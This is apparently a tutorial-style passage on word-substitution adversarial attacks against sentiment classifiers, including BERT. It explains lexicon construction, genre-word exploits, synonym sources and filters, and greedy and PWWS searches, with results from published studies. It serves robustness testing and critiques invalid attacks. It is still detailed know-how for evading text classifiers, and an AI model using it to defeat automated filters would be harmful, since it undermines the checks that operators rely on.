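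A specialist list still has only one entry per word, whatever its sense, and is unreliable outside its field. "Petty" is on the Loughran-McDonald list, but it is neutral in "petty cash". "Default" is negative when it refers to a loan but neutral in a review that mentions a camera's default settings.

### Scores from a language model

A tester can ask a language model to score the words. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) gives a complete example, with a list of about 100 words for online discussions of Brexit. The prompt describes the subject, asks for a score between 0 and 1 for each word, and fixes ten reference points, such as 0.3 for "somewhat", 0.7 for "very" and 1.0 for "completely". GPT-5 answered the prompt five times so that the study would depend less on a single answer.

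These scores measure how strong a word is, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" could both get 0.9. To measure polarity, a tester would have to include both positive and negative words among the reference points. The prompt can also name the genre, so a tester can ask what "hilarious" usually means in a review of a horror film.

Language models are good at this task. Psychologists call the pleasantness of a word its valence, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) cites a test in which model estimates of valence correlated above 0.9 with human ratings. The human ratings were new, which matters because a model may have seen older, published ones during training. The paper recommends checking model estimates against human ratings for a few thousand words. It also notes that human ratings are imprecise. If their reliability is 0.8, no set of estimates can be expected to correlate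 with them above √0.8, or about 0.89.

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) estimates each rating from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible scores, rather than from a single reply. These estimates were generally closer to human ratings than single replies were. Agreement was also better for valence than for some other properties, such as whether people associate a word with men or women.

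Asking one model to rate a word five times does not replace asking a group of people, because similar scores from the model don't show that readers would agree. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings matched people's averages closely but varied much less. Hutto and Gilbert used a group of human raters, so they could drop a word when the raters disagreed about it.

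Asking several models gives more variety, but some of it only reflects differences in how they use the scale. One model may score "quirky" higher than another because it judges the word more favourably, or because it gives high scores to everything. *Machine individuality* (2026) tries to separate these two causes, using human ratings of thousands of words for comparison.

For languages without a large lexicon, a model can translate an existing one. *TriLex* (2025) starts from 6,963 entries in French and Ciluba, a language of Central Africa, and extends them to South African languages such as Zulu and Xhosa. It combines machine translation with corpus statistics and manual checks. The checks are needed because a translation can keep a word's meaning but change its tone, so the original sentiment score no longer fits.

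For an English-language test, a sensible procedure is to collect frequent words from the reviews, have a model score their polarity for that genre, and compare the scores with a human-rated list. The tester can then read through the words where the two disagree, which will include the model's mistakes and words whose polarity depends on the genre.

### Using genre to mislead a classifier

Words whose polarity depends on genre are hard to label in a lexicon, but an attacker can exploit them. A classifier trained on all genres together may treat "hilarious" as praise even in a horror review, where readers take it as mockery. Replacing "laughable" with "hilarious" in such a review could make the classifier score it more favourably without misleading readers.

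Samanta and Mehta (2017) compile the word lists for their attack in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* by counting how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews. They call a word distinctive of one class if it is common there and uncommon in the other. This gives a set of words for each class, D(positive) and D(negative). They also repeat the count within each genre, which gives sets such as D(negative, horror).

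To attack a review of class i in genre g, the program adds these words to its pool of candidates:

D(opposite of i) ∩ D(i, g)

For a negative horror review, the pool of candidate words includes those that are distinctive of positive reviews in general but of negative reviews among horror films. Samanta and Mehta give "hilarious" as an example, although their experiments used action films, comedies and dramas. The pool also contains synonyms and misspellings that are real words, such as "god" for "good". The program works through the review starting with the word that influences the classifier most, and it may delete or insert words as well as replace them.

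The attack targeted a small neural network whose only input was how many times each word appeared. Its accuracy on IMDb reviews was 74.53% before the attack, which was low even for the time.

| Candidates | Accuracy after the attack | Reviews whose label changed | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and misspellings | 57.31% | 42.76% | 0.97 |
| The same, with genre words | 32.55% | 90.64% | 0.92 |

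It may seem odd that 90.64% of labels changed while accuracy fell by only 42 percentage points. The program starts from whatever label the classifier assigns, right or wrong, so some of the changes must have corrected mistakes. Let a be the share of all reviews that went from right to wrong, and b the share that went from wrong to right. With genre words,

a + b = 90.64 and a − b = 74.53 − 32.55 = 41.98

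so a is 66.31. Divided by the 74.53% of reviews that the network had originally classified correctly, this gives an attack success rate of 89%. The same calculation without genre words gives 40%. The genre words therefore helped even more than the accuracies suggest.

Much of that success probably came from changing what the reviews meant. A genre word only has to be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, not a synonym. In one published example, "this one is a real winner" becomes "a real whiner", which a spelling checker would accept but a reader would take as an insult. In the same review, the attack changes "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers" and removes the word "interesting". A negative review complains that the stories "are never elevated into a meaningful whole", and the altered version has "a greatly meaningful whole".

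These examples are invalid, or at best doubtful, and the network is very simple by current standards. The experiment still supports building a separate opinion lexicon for each genre, because the attack exploited the words that a general list gets wrong.

### Whether opinion words are the right targets

An obvious way to test a lexicon is to replace every word on it and measure how far accuracy falls. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Sentiment-Analysis Models using an Aspect-Based Approach* (Vázquez-Hernández, Algredo-Badillo and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on a neural network that rates each aspect of a restaurant separately. For example, given "food is tasteless but the support staff was friendly", the network should rate the food negative and the staff positive. The network gives extra weight to words from opinion lexicons, so these words should be good targets.

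Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues replaced every lexicon word with its closest synonym, which reduced accuracy from 82.60% to 74.48%. In a second attack, they changed only words whose vectors were close to that of the aspect being judged. Accuracy fell to 61.70%, even though the texts were almost unchanged (average similarity 0.99). Taken at face value, these results suggest that changing a few well-chosen words is more effective than replacing the whole lexicon.

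The protocol makes that reading doubtful. The paper mentions changes to "test data" once, but it also says the test set was not affected, and its definition of accuracy after the attack refers to changes in the training set. If the experiment altered the training reviews, it was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a classifier learns from, rather than a word substitution attack. Poor results after training on altered reviews would not show that altered wording can fool a classifier that has already been trained.

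The results also vary surprisingly little. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues tried replacing and deleting words, with five thresholds for how close a word had to be to the aspect. Accuracy always ended between 61.7% and 64.0%, even though a strict threshold changes far fewer words than a loose one. In all five examples they print for the strictest threshold, the "altered" text is identical to the original. Most of the drop may have come from something other than the choice of words, such as how they prepared the data or trained the network. The experiment is not evidence for or against targeting the words tied to an aspect until someone repeats it with altered test reviews and an unchanged classifier.

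The words attackers replace when they are free to choose provide better evidence. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compares four automatic attacks with handmade attacks by 43 people. The target was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model related to BERT, trained on IMDb reviews. The people produced 170 altered reviews, and the analysis covers only the human and automatic texts that other readers still found to have the original sentiment. Mozes and colleagues looked up the replaced words and their replacements in a general opinion lexicon.

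| Attacker | Replaced words in the lexicon | Replacements in the lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| SememePSO | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% |

People targeted opinion words more often than the automated attacks did, but the difference was statistically significant only for BAE, an attack in which a language model proposes the new words. Even so, more than three quarters of the words people replaced were not in the opinion lexicon. The share of opinion words was about the same in successful and unsuccessful attempts, with no statistically significant difference. Success correlated modestly (0.26) with how strongly the replaced words affected the classifier's output.

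The analysis doesn't give the share of lexicon words in the original reviews, so the percentages don't show how much the attackers preferred opinion words. If that share was around 10%, all five favoured them, but if it was around 20%, most hardly did. The percentages do show that restricting an attack to a lexicon would have ruled out most of the replacements the attackers made.

People also needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per review, while SememePSO needed about 140,000 for each success. People's replacements were typically a little over half as common in the training reviews as the original words, whereas TextFooler's were about twelve times rarer than the originals. A fluent speaker can think of an ordinary word that fits the sentence, but an opinion lexicon doesn't help with that.

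The lexicon will lack some opinion words. Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, give a way to judge how common these gaps are. For each review, they found the words that most influenced a neural network, then checked whether those words pointed to the label it had predicted. On a sample of film-review sentences, the score was 0.56 when they looked up the words in SentiWordNet and 0.85 when people judged them, so a good part of the apparent mismatch came from the lexicon.

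Even a complete opinion lexicon would miss some of the words a classifier relies on. Chen and Ji show two networks that both correctly label a sentence about "a truly moving experience" as positive. One relied on "perfect", "comfort" and "truly", the other on "a", "moving" and "can". No lexicon would list "a" or "can" as praise. In another of their examples, an attack changed the label of a sentence about an actor's "moving performance" by replacing "performance" with "play" and "films" with "movie", while leaving "moving", the only clear opinion word, unchanged.

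Trained classifiers come to rely on such words because they learn from the same differences in word frequency that the counting formula measures. If "supposedly" appears 10 times per 100,000 words in positive reviews and 40 times in negative ones, its score is -2, the same as for "hilarious" in horror films. Few people would call "supposedly" an opinion word, but a classifier can use it as a sign of a bad review. A list built from counts will contain many such words, most of which a list built from human ratings will leave out.

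When the tester can't query the classifier, counts from similar reviews are the better guide to which words might change the label. The human-rated list shows which words are most likely to change the meaning when replaced. For example, Mozes and colleagues found that people had replaced "best" with "worst", TextFooler had replaced "worst" with "greatest", and SememePSO had replaced "terrible" with "terrific". Replacing "films" with "movies" doesn't carry this risk, so words that influence the classifier but express no opinion are often safer targets. A tester who can query the classifier can find these words more directly from its responses.

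## Building the dictionary of replacement words

After choosing a word to attack, such as "terrible" in "The acting is terrible", a tester needs words that could replace it. Most published attacks take them from one of four sources: the synonym sets of WordNet, the units of meaning in a dictionary called HowNet, the word's neighbours among word vectors, or a language model that fills gaps in sentences. All four also return words that are not synonyms. For "terrible", these can include words that weaken the complaint or turn it into praise, so the tester has to filter the list.

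### WordNet synonyms

WordNet gives each meaning of a word its own set of synonyms. HyperDic, an online dictionary based on WordNet, shows "terrible" in four sets.

| Meaning | Other words in the set |
|---|---|
| causing fear | awful, dire, direful, dread, dreaded, dreadful, fearful, fearsome, frightening, horrendous, horrific |
| exceptionally bad | atrocious, abominable, awful, dreadful, painful, unspeakable |
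| intensely unpleasant | severe, wicked |
| extreme in degree | frightful, awful, tremendous |

An attack that merges the four sets of synonyms for "terrible" gets 19 replacements, but only the six listed under "exceptionally bad" keep the reviewer's meaning in "The acting is terrible". "Severe" can replace "terrible" in "a terrible cough", an example from Infoplease's *Synonyms of terrible*, but it doesn't suit a performance. "Tremendous" is worse, because "The acting is tremendous" is praise.

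WordNet also has gaps. "Horrible" is in none of the four sets, though many people would think of it first.

### HowNet sememes

A sememe is a smallest unit of meaning. HowNet has about 2,000 sememes and uses them to describe each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses HowNet to build an attack called SememePSO, in which one word may replace another if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. Mozes and colleagues later compared this attack and others with human attackers.

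This rule produces much longer lists than WordNet. To compare the sources, Zang and colleagues used each with the same simple search to attack BERT on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences.

| Source | Average number of replacements | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, filtered by a language model | 3.27 | 56.2% |
| WordNet | 3.08 | 64.6% |
| HowNet | 10.97 | 74.8% |

HowNet's lists are longer than WordNet's partly because words with the same sememes can refer to quite different things. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet supplied more than 60 replacements, including "cake", "ham" and "popcorn". In a sentence about a broken pie dish, replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the facts but not the sentiment, so the result could still be a valid example.

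When the dictionary matches opinion words loosely, a replacement can change the opinion itself. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) adapts English attacks to Chinese and gives an example from a review in which a shopper called a screen's colours "very terrible". The attack replaced the Chinese word for "terrible" with a word from HowNet that the paper translates as "mediocre". The classifier labelled the original review negative with 95% confidence and the altered one positive with 85% confidence, although the shopper still advised against buying.

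In English SST-2 sentences altered to fool BERT, human readers found that HowNet's replacements preserved the original sentiment about as well as those from other sources. They gave the original label to 72.0% of the sentences altered by SememePSO, which uses HowNet, compared with 66.5% for an attack using WordNet and 74.5% for one using word vectors. These differences were not statistically significant. Readers gave the original label to 90.0% of unaltered sentences.

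### Why "good" is close to "bad"

Word vectors can supply as many replacements as a tester wants, because every word has a nearest neighbour, a second nearest and so on. A program learns the vectors from large amounts of text by giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This relies on the assumption that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) calls the distributional hypothesis.

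Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close together. "Good" and "bad" both fit "The acting was ..." and "a ... film", and both often appear near "plot" and "ending". *sense2vec* (2015) shows this effect in vectors learned from IMDb reviews, with separate vectors for adjectives in positive and negative reviews. In negative reviews, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "terrible" (similarity 0.905), "horrible" (0.872), "awful" (0.870) and "good" (0.863). "Good" was closer to "bad" than "stupid" (0.845) was.

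The problem also occurs in other languages. In a Turkish test, *Generating Word and Document Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (2020) found that "good" and "bad" were each other's nearest neighbours. The problem affects whole sentences too. *SoftMCL* (2024) points out that two sentences with similar wording get similar representations even if one contains "good" and the other "bad".

### Counter-fitting

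Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct finished vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They measure the distance between two words by the angle between their vectors:

d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Counter-fitting then moves the vectors to minimize the sum of three penalties, where d is the distance before counter-fitting and d' is the distance after it.

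1. **Push antonyms apart.** Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − d'), so the penalty disappears once the vectors are at right angles.
2. **Pull synonyms together.** Each synonym pair adds d', so the penalty disappears only when the vectors point in the same direction.
3. **Keep the rest in place.** Each pair of words that started out close together (within a distance of 0.2) adds max(0, d' − d), so the penalty grows as former neighbours drift apart.

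Suppose "good" and "bad" start at a distance of 0.3. The pair then adds 0.7 to the total, and moving "good" away from "bad" reduces this amount. Suppose also that "good" has a close neighbour, "nice", at a distance of 0.15. If only "good" moves and its distance from "nice" grows to 0.40, the third penalty adds 0.25. Moving "nice" as well therefore gives the lowest total, even if "nice" is in neither list.

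This indirect effect matters because the lists are short compared with the vocabulary. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for 76,427 words. They examined 17 word pairs that had badly wrong similarity scores in the original vectors. Counter-fitting fixed eight of them, including five that were on neither list. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

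Before counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". For GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. It rose to 0.52 with only WordNet's antonyms and to 0.46 with only synonyms.

But removing antonyms doesn't guarantee that synonyms take their place. After counter-fitting, "American" and "Australian" disappeared from the neighbours of "British", and "London" and "BBC" moved up. Counter-fitting also doesn't separate "terrible" from "mediocre" unless someone lists them as antonyms. A tester could add such pairs, as Mrkšić and colleagues did with "Chinese" and "Indian" for a restaurant search system. In *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues adjust word vectors for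 sentiment. This helps separate praise from criticism, but "boring" and "frightening" can both be negative without being interchangeable.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used counter-fitted vectors to attack a neural network trained on IMDb reviews. For each word, the attack took up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance and kept the four that a language model rated most likely in the sentence. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" became "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". The network's label changed from negative, at 78.0% confidence, to positive, at 59.8%.

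These are good replacements for "terrible", but the same review also contains a bad replacement. "The one part I considered slightly funny" became "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is not grammatical.

### Words proposed in context

A masked language model such as BERT is trained to fill gaps in text, so an attacker can hide "terrible" and use the model's predictions for the gap as replacements. Unlike the other three sources, this one uses the rest of the sentence from the start. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, illustrate the advantage with "The restaurant service was poor". A list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke", while a model that uses the context could predict "terrible".

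The drawback is that hiding the word also hides its meaning. If the whole text is "The acting is terrible", the model receives only "The acting is ...", which "superb" fits as well as "awful" does. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". They take BERT's 50 most likely words and remove those that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence's computed similarity to the original too low.

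Some attacks leave the original word visible while the model predicts likely words for that position, which is meant to produce closer matches. A tester can now also prompt a large language model for a synonym that fits the sentence. The suggestions still need filtering, because a fluent one can be milder than the original word or praise something else.

### Filtering the candidates

Checking the part of speech first makes sense because it is quick. "Terrible" is an adjective, so this check excludes "terror" and "terribly" as replacements. TextFooler applies this rule loosely, letting nouns and verbs replace each other. In one of its altered news reports, which Chiang and Lee reproduce, "Unions representing workers" became "Syndicates portrayal worker".

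The replacement then needs the right inflection. To replace "films", the program reduces it to "film", finds "movie" and restores the plural. Doing this for HowNet also lets Zang and colleagues find more replacements. The superlative of "tedious" is "most tedious", so an attack that swaps single words can't use it to replace "dullest". Replacing "terrible" with "awful" in "a terrible film" also requires changing "a" to "an".

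Filtering by word sense is harder because a word's sense depends on the sentence. WordNet attacks often merge all of a word's synonym sets, and HowNet's rule accepts a replacement if any of its senses matches any sense of the original word. A program that first identifies the sense of "terrible" can use only the set for "exceptionally bad", which removes "severe" and "tremendous". But strict filtering also loses some good replacements, such as "horrific". Readers would accept "horrific acting", but WordNet lists "horrific" only under the meaning "causing fear".

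The last filter compares polarities in an opinion lexicon. If p(w) is the score of the original word and p(r) the score of its replacement, the rule is:

sign of p(r) = sign of p(w)

A polarity filter removes "good" as a replacement for "bad", and "tremendous" as a replacement for "terrible" if the lexicon scores "tremendous" as positive. *Towards Controlled Transformation of Sentiment in Sentences* (2019) deliberately reverses a sentence's sentiment by replacing a word with its nearest neighbour among words of the opposite polarity. An attack without a polarity filter can reverse the sentiment by accident.

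The tester must also decide what to do with words missing from the lexicon. Rejecting them all is safe but shortens the dictionary. In an attack on a lexicon classifier, it can also remove the most useful replacements, which are words the classifier's lexicon doesn't list, such as Oliveira Júnior's "wicked". The polarity filter therefore needs a different lexicon from the classifier's.

Checking opinion words doesn't catch changes to other words in the sentence. In the Chinese tests, a masked language model replaced the Chinese for "there is no" with "use" in a hotel guest's complaint that there was no Wi-Fi. A sign check would probably miss this change, because "use" is not an opinion word. The printed English translation of the altered review still says "There is no WiFi", which hides the change.

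### Strength

Replacing "good" with "acceptable" keeps the polarity but weakens the judgement. Hutto and Gilbert's lexicon puts "great" at 0.78 and "okay" at 0.23, so a filter that checks only the sign would allow either to replace the other. A second rule can limit the difference:

|p(w) − p(r)| ≤ t

With t set at 0.3, the filter would reject "okay" as a replacement for "great", because the difference is 0.55. A suitable t depends on what the classifier predicts. If it predicts a star rating, even a small loss of strength may justify a different rating. If it chooses only between positive and negative, "The acting is okay" might still count as positive, and the correct label for a text with other clear opinions can stay the same when one word is weakened.

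Mixed reviews need a stricter limit on how much a replacement can change a word's score. Replacing "charming" (+0.7) with a milder word (+0.2) in "The film is charming but slow" lowers the total from +0.4 to -0.1. A reader may agree that the new sentence is unfavourable, in which case the changed label would not be an error.

Published attacks quite often weaken the opinion in a text. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", much as HowNet turned the "terrible" screen colours into "mediocre" ones. People also make such substitutions. In an example from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), a person changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies", and the classifier switched to positive. The review as a whole is still a complaint, since the reviewer also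 mentions planning to finish a nap, but a dictionary that lists "simple" as a replacement for "dull" would distort the meaning of a short sentence more.

### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined how many of the words these sources supply are synonyms. Their main test used news reports that a BERT classifier sorts by topic. They used a program to identify each word's sense in its sentence, then used WordNet to check whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense, a synonym in another sense, an antonym or another form of the same word.

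For WordNet, they examined 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, an attack that draws on WordNet. For the other sources, they took 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 20.2% | 75.4% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
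| BERT, word hidden | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 96.4% |
| BERT, word visible | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 93.3% |

A list of 30 candidates from the counter-fitted vectors contained an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every five lists. In their appendix, Chiang and Lee count the same 26,600 WordNet replacements slightly differently and find that 16.2% are synonyms in the right sense.

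The results were similar for sentiment. When TextFooler attacked BERT, synonyms that matched the original word's sense made up 0.9% of its replacements on SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDb. About nine in ten replacements were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word.

These shares are probably too low, because WordNet's criteria for synonyms are strict. Under them, "horrible" would count as unrelated to "terrible", and "horrific" as a synonym in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee require a valid replacement to be at least a WordNet synonym, and they did not ask people to judge the many words that failed this test. Even a more lenient test would reject many of those words, though, because they are clearly wrong. For "Team" in a headline about a private space flight, the candidates from the counter-fitted vectors included "Appliance", "Computers" and "Chore".

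The usual automatic filters caught only some of the errors. One common filter requires a minimum similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement. Chiang and Lee measured how well such a filter separates synonyms with the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of word to exclude | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
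| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The high score for antonyms suggests that counter-fitting works as designed. But the filter hardly detects wrong senses. It also ranks "recommends" above "commend" as a replacement for "recommend", because forms of the same word have very similar vectors. Raising the minimum similarity can therefore make the grammar worse. TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler, used right-sense synonyms for only 4.3% of its replacements in the news reports, while 43.2% were other forms of the original word.

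A filter that compares whole sentences did no better with antonyms, giving sentences with antonyms about the same similarity scores as sentences with synonyms. Even substituting random common words usually left the similarity above 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee also took 1,039 correct sentences and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

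Their first recommendation is to use only the WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence. They also advise testing each filter on altered sentences before relying on it. Attack designers seldom shorten their candidate lists to improve quality, because shorter lists tend to lower the attack's success rate. TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word, while Alzantot and colleagues considered eight, using the same kind of vectors.

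### Chinese and Bangla

Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so a program has to divide a sentence into words before it can look them up. Many words consist of several characters, and replacing only one character can produce nonsense. Liu, Cai and Qi used a free tool called Jieba to divide the text. They also chose a masked language model that can propose words of several characters, because many others propose only one character at a time.

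The attacks targeted a BERT classifier on online shopping reviews, with and without a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9. Four volunteers rated 30 altered reviews from each source on a scale from 1 to 5. All the rated reviews met the minimum.

| Source | Success rate without the minimum | Success rate with it | Sentiment preserved | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.2% | 56.5% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
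| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 3.41 | 3.70 |

HowNet had the higher success rate but the lower ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that the classifier usually withstands common synonyms, so successful attacks tend to use distant ones. This can happen in any language. An attack searches for words that change the label, and a wrong dictionary entry often changes it more easily than a right one. Even a dictionary with few errors can therefore produce many invalid examples.

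The way they used HowNet may have made this worse. They took the five most similar words for each original word, while Zang and colleagues required identical sememes and the same part of speech. The low ratings therefore don't show that HowNet is a poor source for Chinese in general.

Replacement words are also harder to find in languages with fewer dictionaries and models. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on text in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. Their own word substitution attack takes its replacements from XLM-RoBERTa, a masked language model trained on 100 languages. Against one sentiment classifier, it succeeded on 30.5% of texts from the collection the classifier was trained on and 25.6% of texts from a different collection.

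In a larger benchmark with five models and four collections of texts, the same attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with 32.1% for TextFooler and 54.2% for BAE. The benchmark models had been trained on altered texts to make them more robust, so these rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones or with those for ordinary English classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues think their attack needs a masked language model made specifically for Bangla.

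A high success rate doesn't show that an attack's replacements are good, either. Ahmed and colleagues checked meaning only with a computed similarity score, which they say can be too generous for short Bangla texts. Some of BAE's successes may therefore have changed the sentence's sentiment, and Bangla readers would have to check the sentences to find out how many did.

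## Choosing words and replacements against a trained classifier

A replacement dictionary lists the swaps an attacker may make but doesn't show which ones will change the classifier's label. A review with ten replaceable words and five replacements for each has 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible versions, and testing them all at ten queries a second would take ten weeks.

A greedy search needs about 60 queries for the same review. It first deletes each of the ten words in turn to measure how much the classifier depends on it, which takes 10 queries. It then takes the words in order of importance, tries the five replacements for each and keeps the best, which takes up to 50 more. It never returns to an earlier word, so it leaves nearly all combinations untested.

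A tester could also try every individual swap and every pair of swaps. For ten words with five possible replacements each, this takes 50 + 45 × 25 = 1,175 queries, which is feasible, but a long review with 100 replaceable words takes more than 124,000.

### Ranking the words

TextFooler, the greedy attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by a deletion score:

I(w) = P(x) − P(x without w)

Here P is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.72, "superb" scores 0.20. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, this doubles the word's score but doesn't change the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label already lowers P more than one that doesn't. TextFooler then skips function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing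 them would usually ruin the grammar.

The deletion score requires one query per word, so a 200-word review takes 200 queries before the attack tries any replacements. It also measures the effect of removing a word, although the attack will replace it. In "never dull", deleting "never" turns praise into criticism, so "never" gets a high score, but no synonym of "never" would have the same effect. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues similarly object that deleting a word changes the context of the remaining words, which distorts the score.

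A tester who has the classifier's parameters can rank the words by gradient instead. The gradient measures how much the classifier's error would change if a word's vector moved slightly. One forward pass through the network computes the output and one backward pass computes the gradients for all the words, so 200 words take the same two passes as 10.

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) used this ranking to attack a BERT model that labels tweets positive, neutral or negative. BERT splits some words into pieces, so they averaged the gradients of each word's pieces. They tried to replace only words above a set importance. The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, 64.9% of those the model had labelled negative, and replaced two words on average.

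That rate overstates the damage, because an attack also counted as a success if it only lowered the model's confidence in "negative" below 0.5. The model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 70.3%. If those figures cover all 27,481 tweets in the collection, the model classified about 2,760 fewer tweets correctly, which is slightly more than half the number of successful attacks.

### PWWS

The most influential word in a review may have no useful replacement. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore rank each word by its importance and by what its best replacement achieves. Their attack, PWWS, calculates

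H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

from two measurements:

- Sᵢ, the saliency of the word, is the drop in the correct label's probability when a marker for an unknown word takes its place.
- ΔPᵢ is the largest drop that any of the word's replacements achieves.

The softmax turns the saliencies into weights that add up to 1:

softmax(S)ᵢ = e^Sᵢ / (e^S₁ + … + e^Sₙ)

Suppose "masterpiece" has a saliency of 0.40, but its best replacement lowers the probability by only 0.05. "Gripping" has a saliency of 0.10, and its best replacement lowers the probability by 0.20. Ranking by saliency alone puts "masterpiece" first. PWWS puts "gripping" first, because the weight of "masterpiece" is only e^0.30, or 1.35, times that of "gripping", while its drop is a quarter as large. Saliencies lie between -1 and 1, so the weights usually differ little and the order depends mostly on how much each word's best replacement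 lowers the probability.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler methods on IMDb film reviews, using WordNet synonyms for every method. They attacked two older kinds of neural network: a CNN, which detects patterns among a few neighbouring words, and an LSTM, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. Before the attacks, the CNN's accuracy was 86.6% and the LSTM's was 84.9%.

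| Method | CNN: accuracy under attack | CNN: words changed | LSTM: accuracy under attack | LSTM: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.4% | 22.0% | 37.8% | 17.8% |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient | 37.4% | 20.5% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Best synonym, in reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Best synonym, by saliency | 9.6% | 14.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

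The attacks' success depended mostly on choosing the right synonym. An attack that replaced words in the order they appeared in the review did about as well as one that ranked them by saliency. The main benefit of PWWS was that it changed fewer words, especially against the CNN.

The gradient did badly at choosing synonyms. It describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, but the replacement's vector may be some distance away. Gradients are more reliable for deciding what to test first than for predicting the result.

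### A greedy attack step by step

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is charming, the acting is superb and the ending is moving" positive with a probability of 0.92, and the dictionary has two replacements for each of four words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word | Deletion score | Positive after the better swap | Positive after the other swap |
|---|---|---|---|
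| charming | 0.26 | enchanting: 0.71 | delightful: 0.88 |
| superb | 0.20 | outstanding: 0.74 | excellent: 0.90 |
| moving | 0.13 | poignant: 0.80 | touching: 0.86 |
| film | 0.02 | picture: 0.84 | movie: 0.91 |

The attack starts with "charming", tries both replacements and keeps "enchanting", which lowers the probability to 0.71. It then tries the replacements for "superb" in the altered sentence. "Outstanding" gives 0.62 and "excellent" 0.69, so it keeps "outstanding". If the attack may change only two words, it stops here and fails because the label is still positive.

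Swapping in only "poignant" and "picture" would have succeeded, lowering the probability to 0.47 and making the label negative. Each of these swaps has a weaker effect on its own than the two that the attack chose. But a trained classifier responds to combinations of words. If the effects of the two swaps added up, the probability would have fallen only to 0.72. "Enchanting" and "outstanding" may often appear together in favourable reviews, so the second partly undoes the effect of the first, while "poignant picture" may be a phrase from unfavourable ones.

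Without the limit of two words, the greedy attack still succeeds. "Poignant" lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.54, and "picture" lowers it to 0.45. The attack uses 13 queries, including one for the original text and four for the deletions, and changes four of the 13 words when two would have been enough. A greedy search is faster, but it often makes more changes for a reader to notice.

PWWS is even less able than TextFooler to account for the combined effect of replacements, because it chooses every replacement using the original text and then applies them in order. TextFooler tests each replacement in the text as altered so far.

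### Searching with many texts at once

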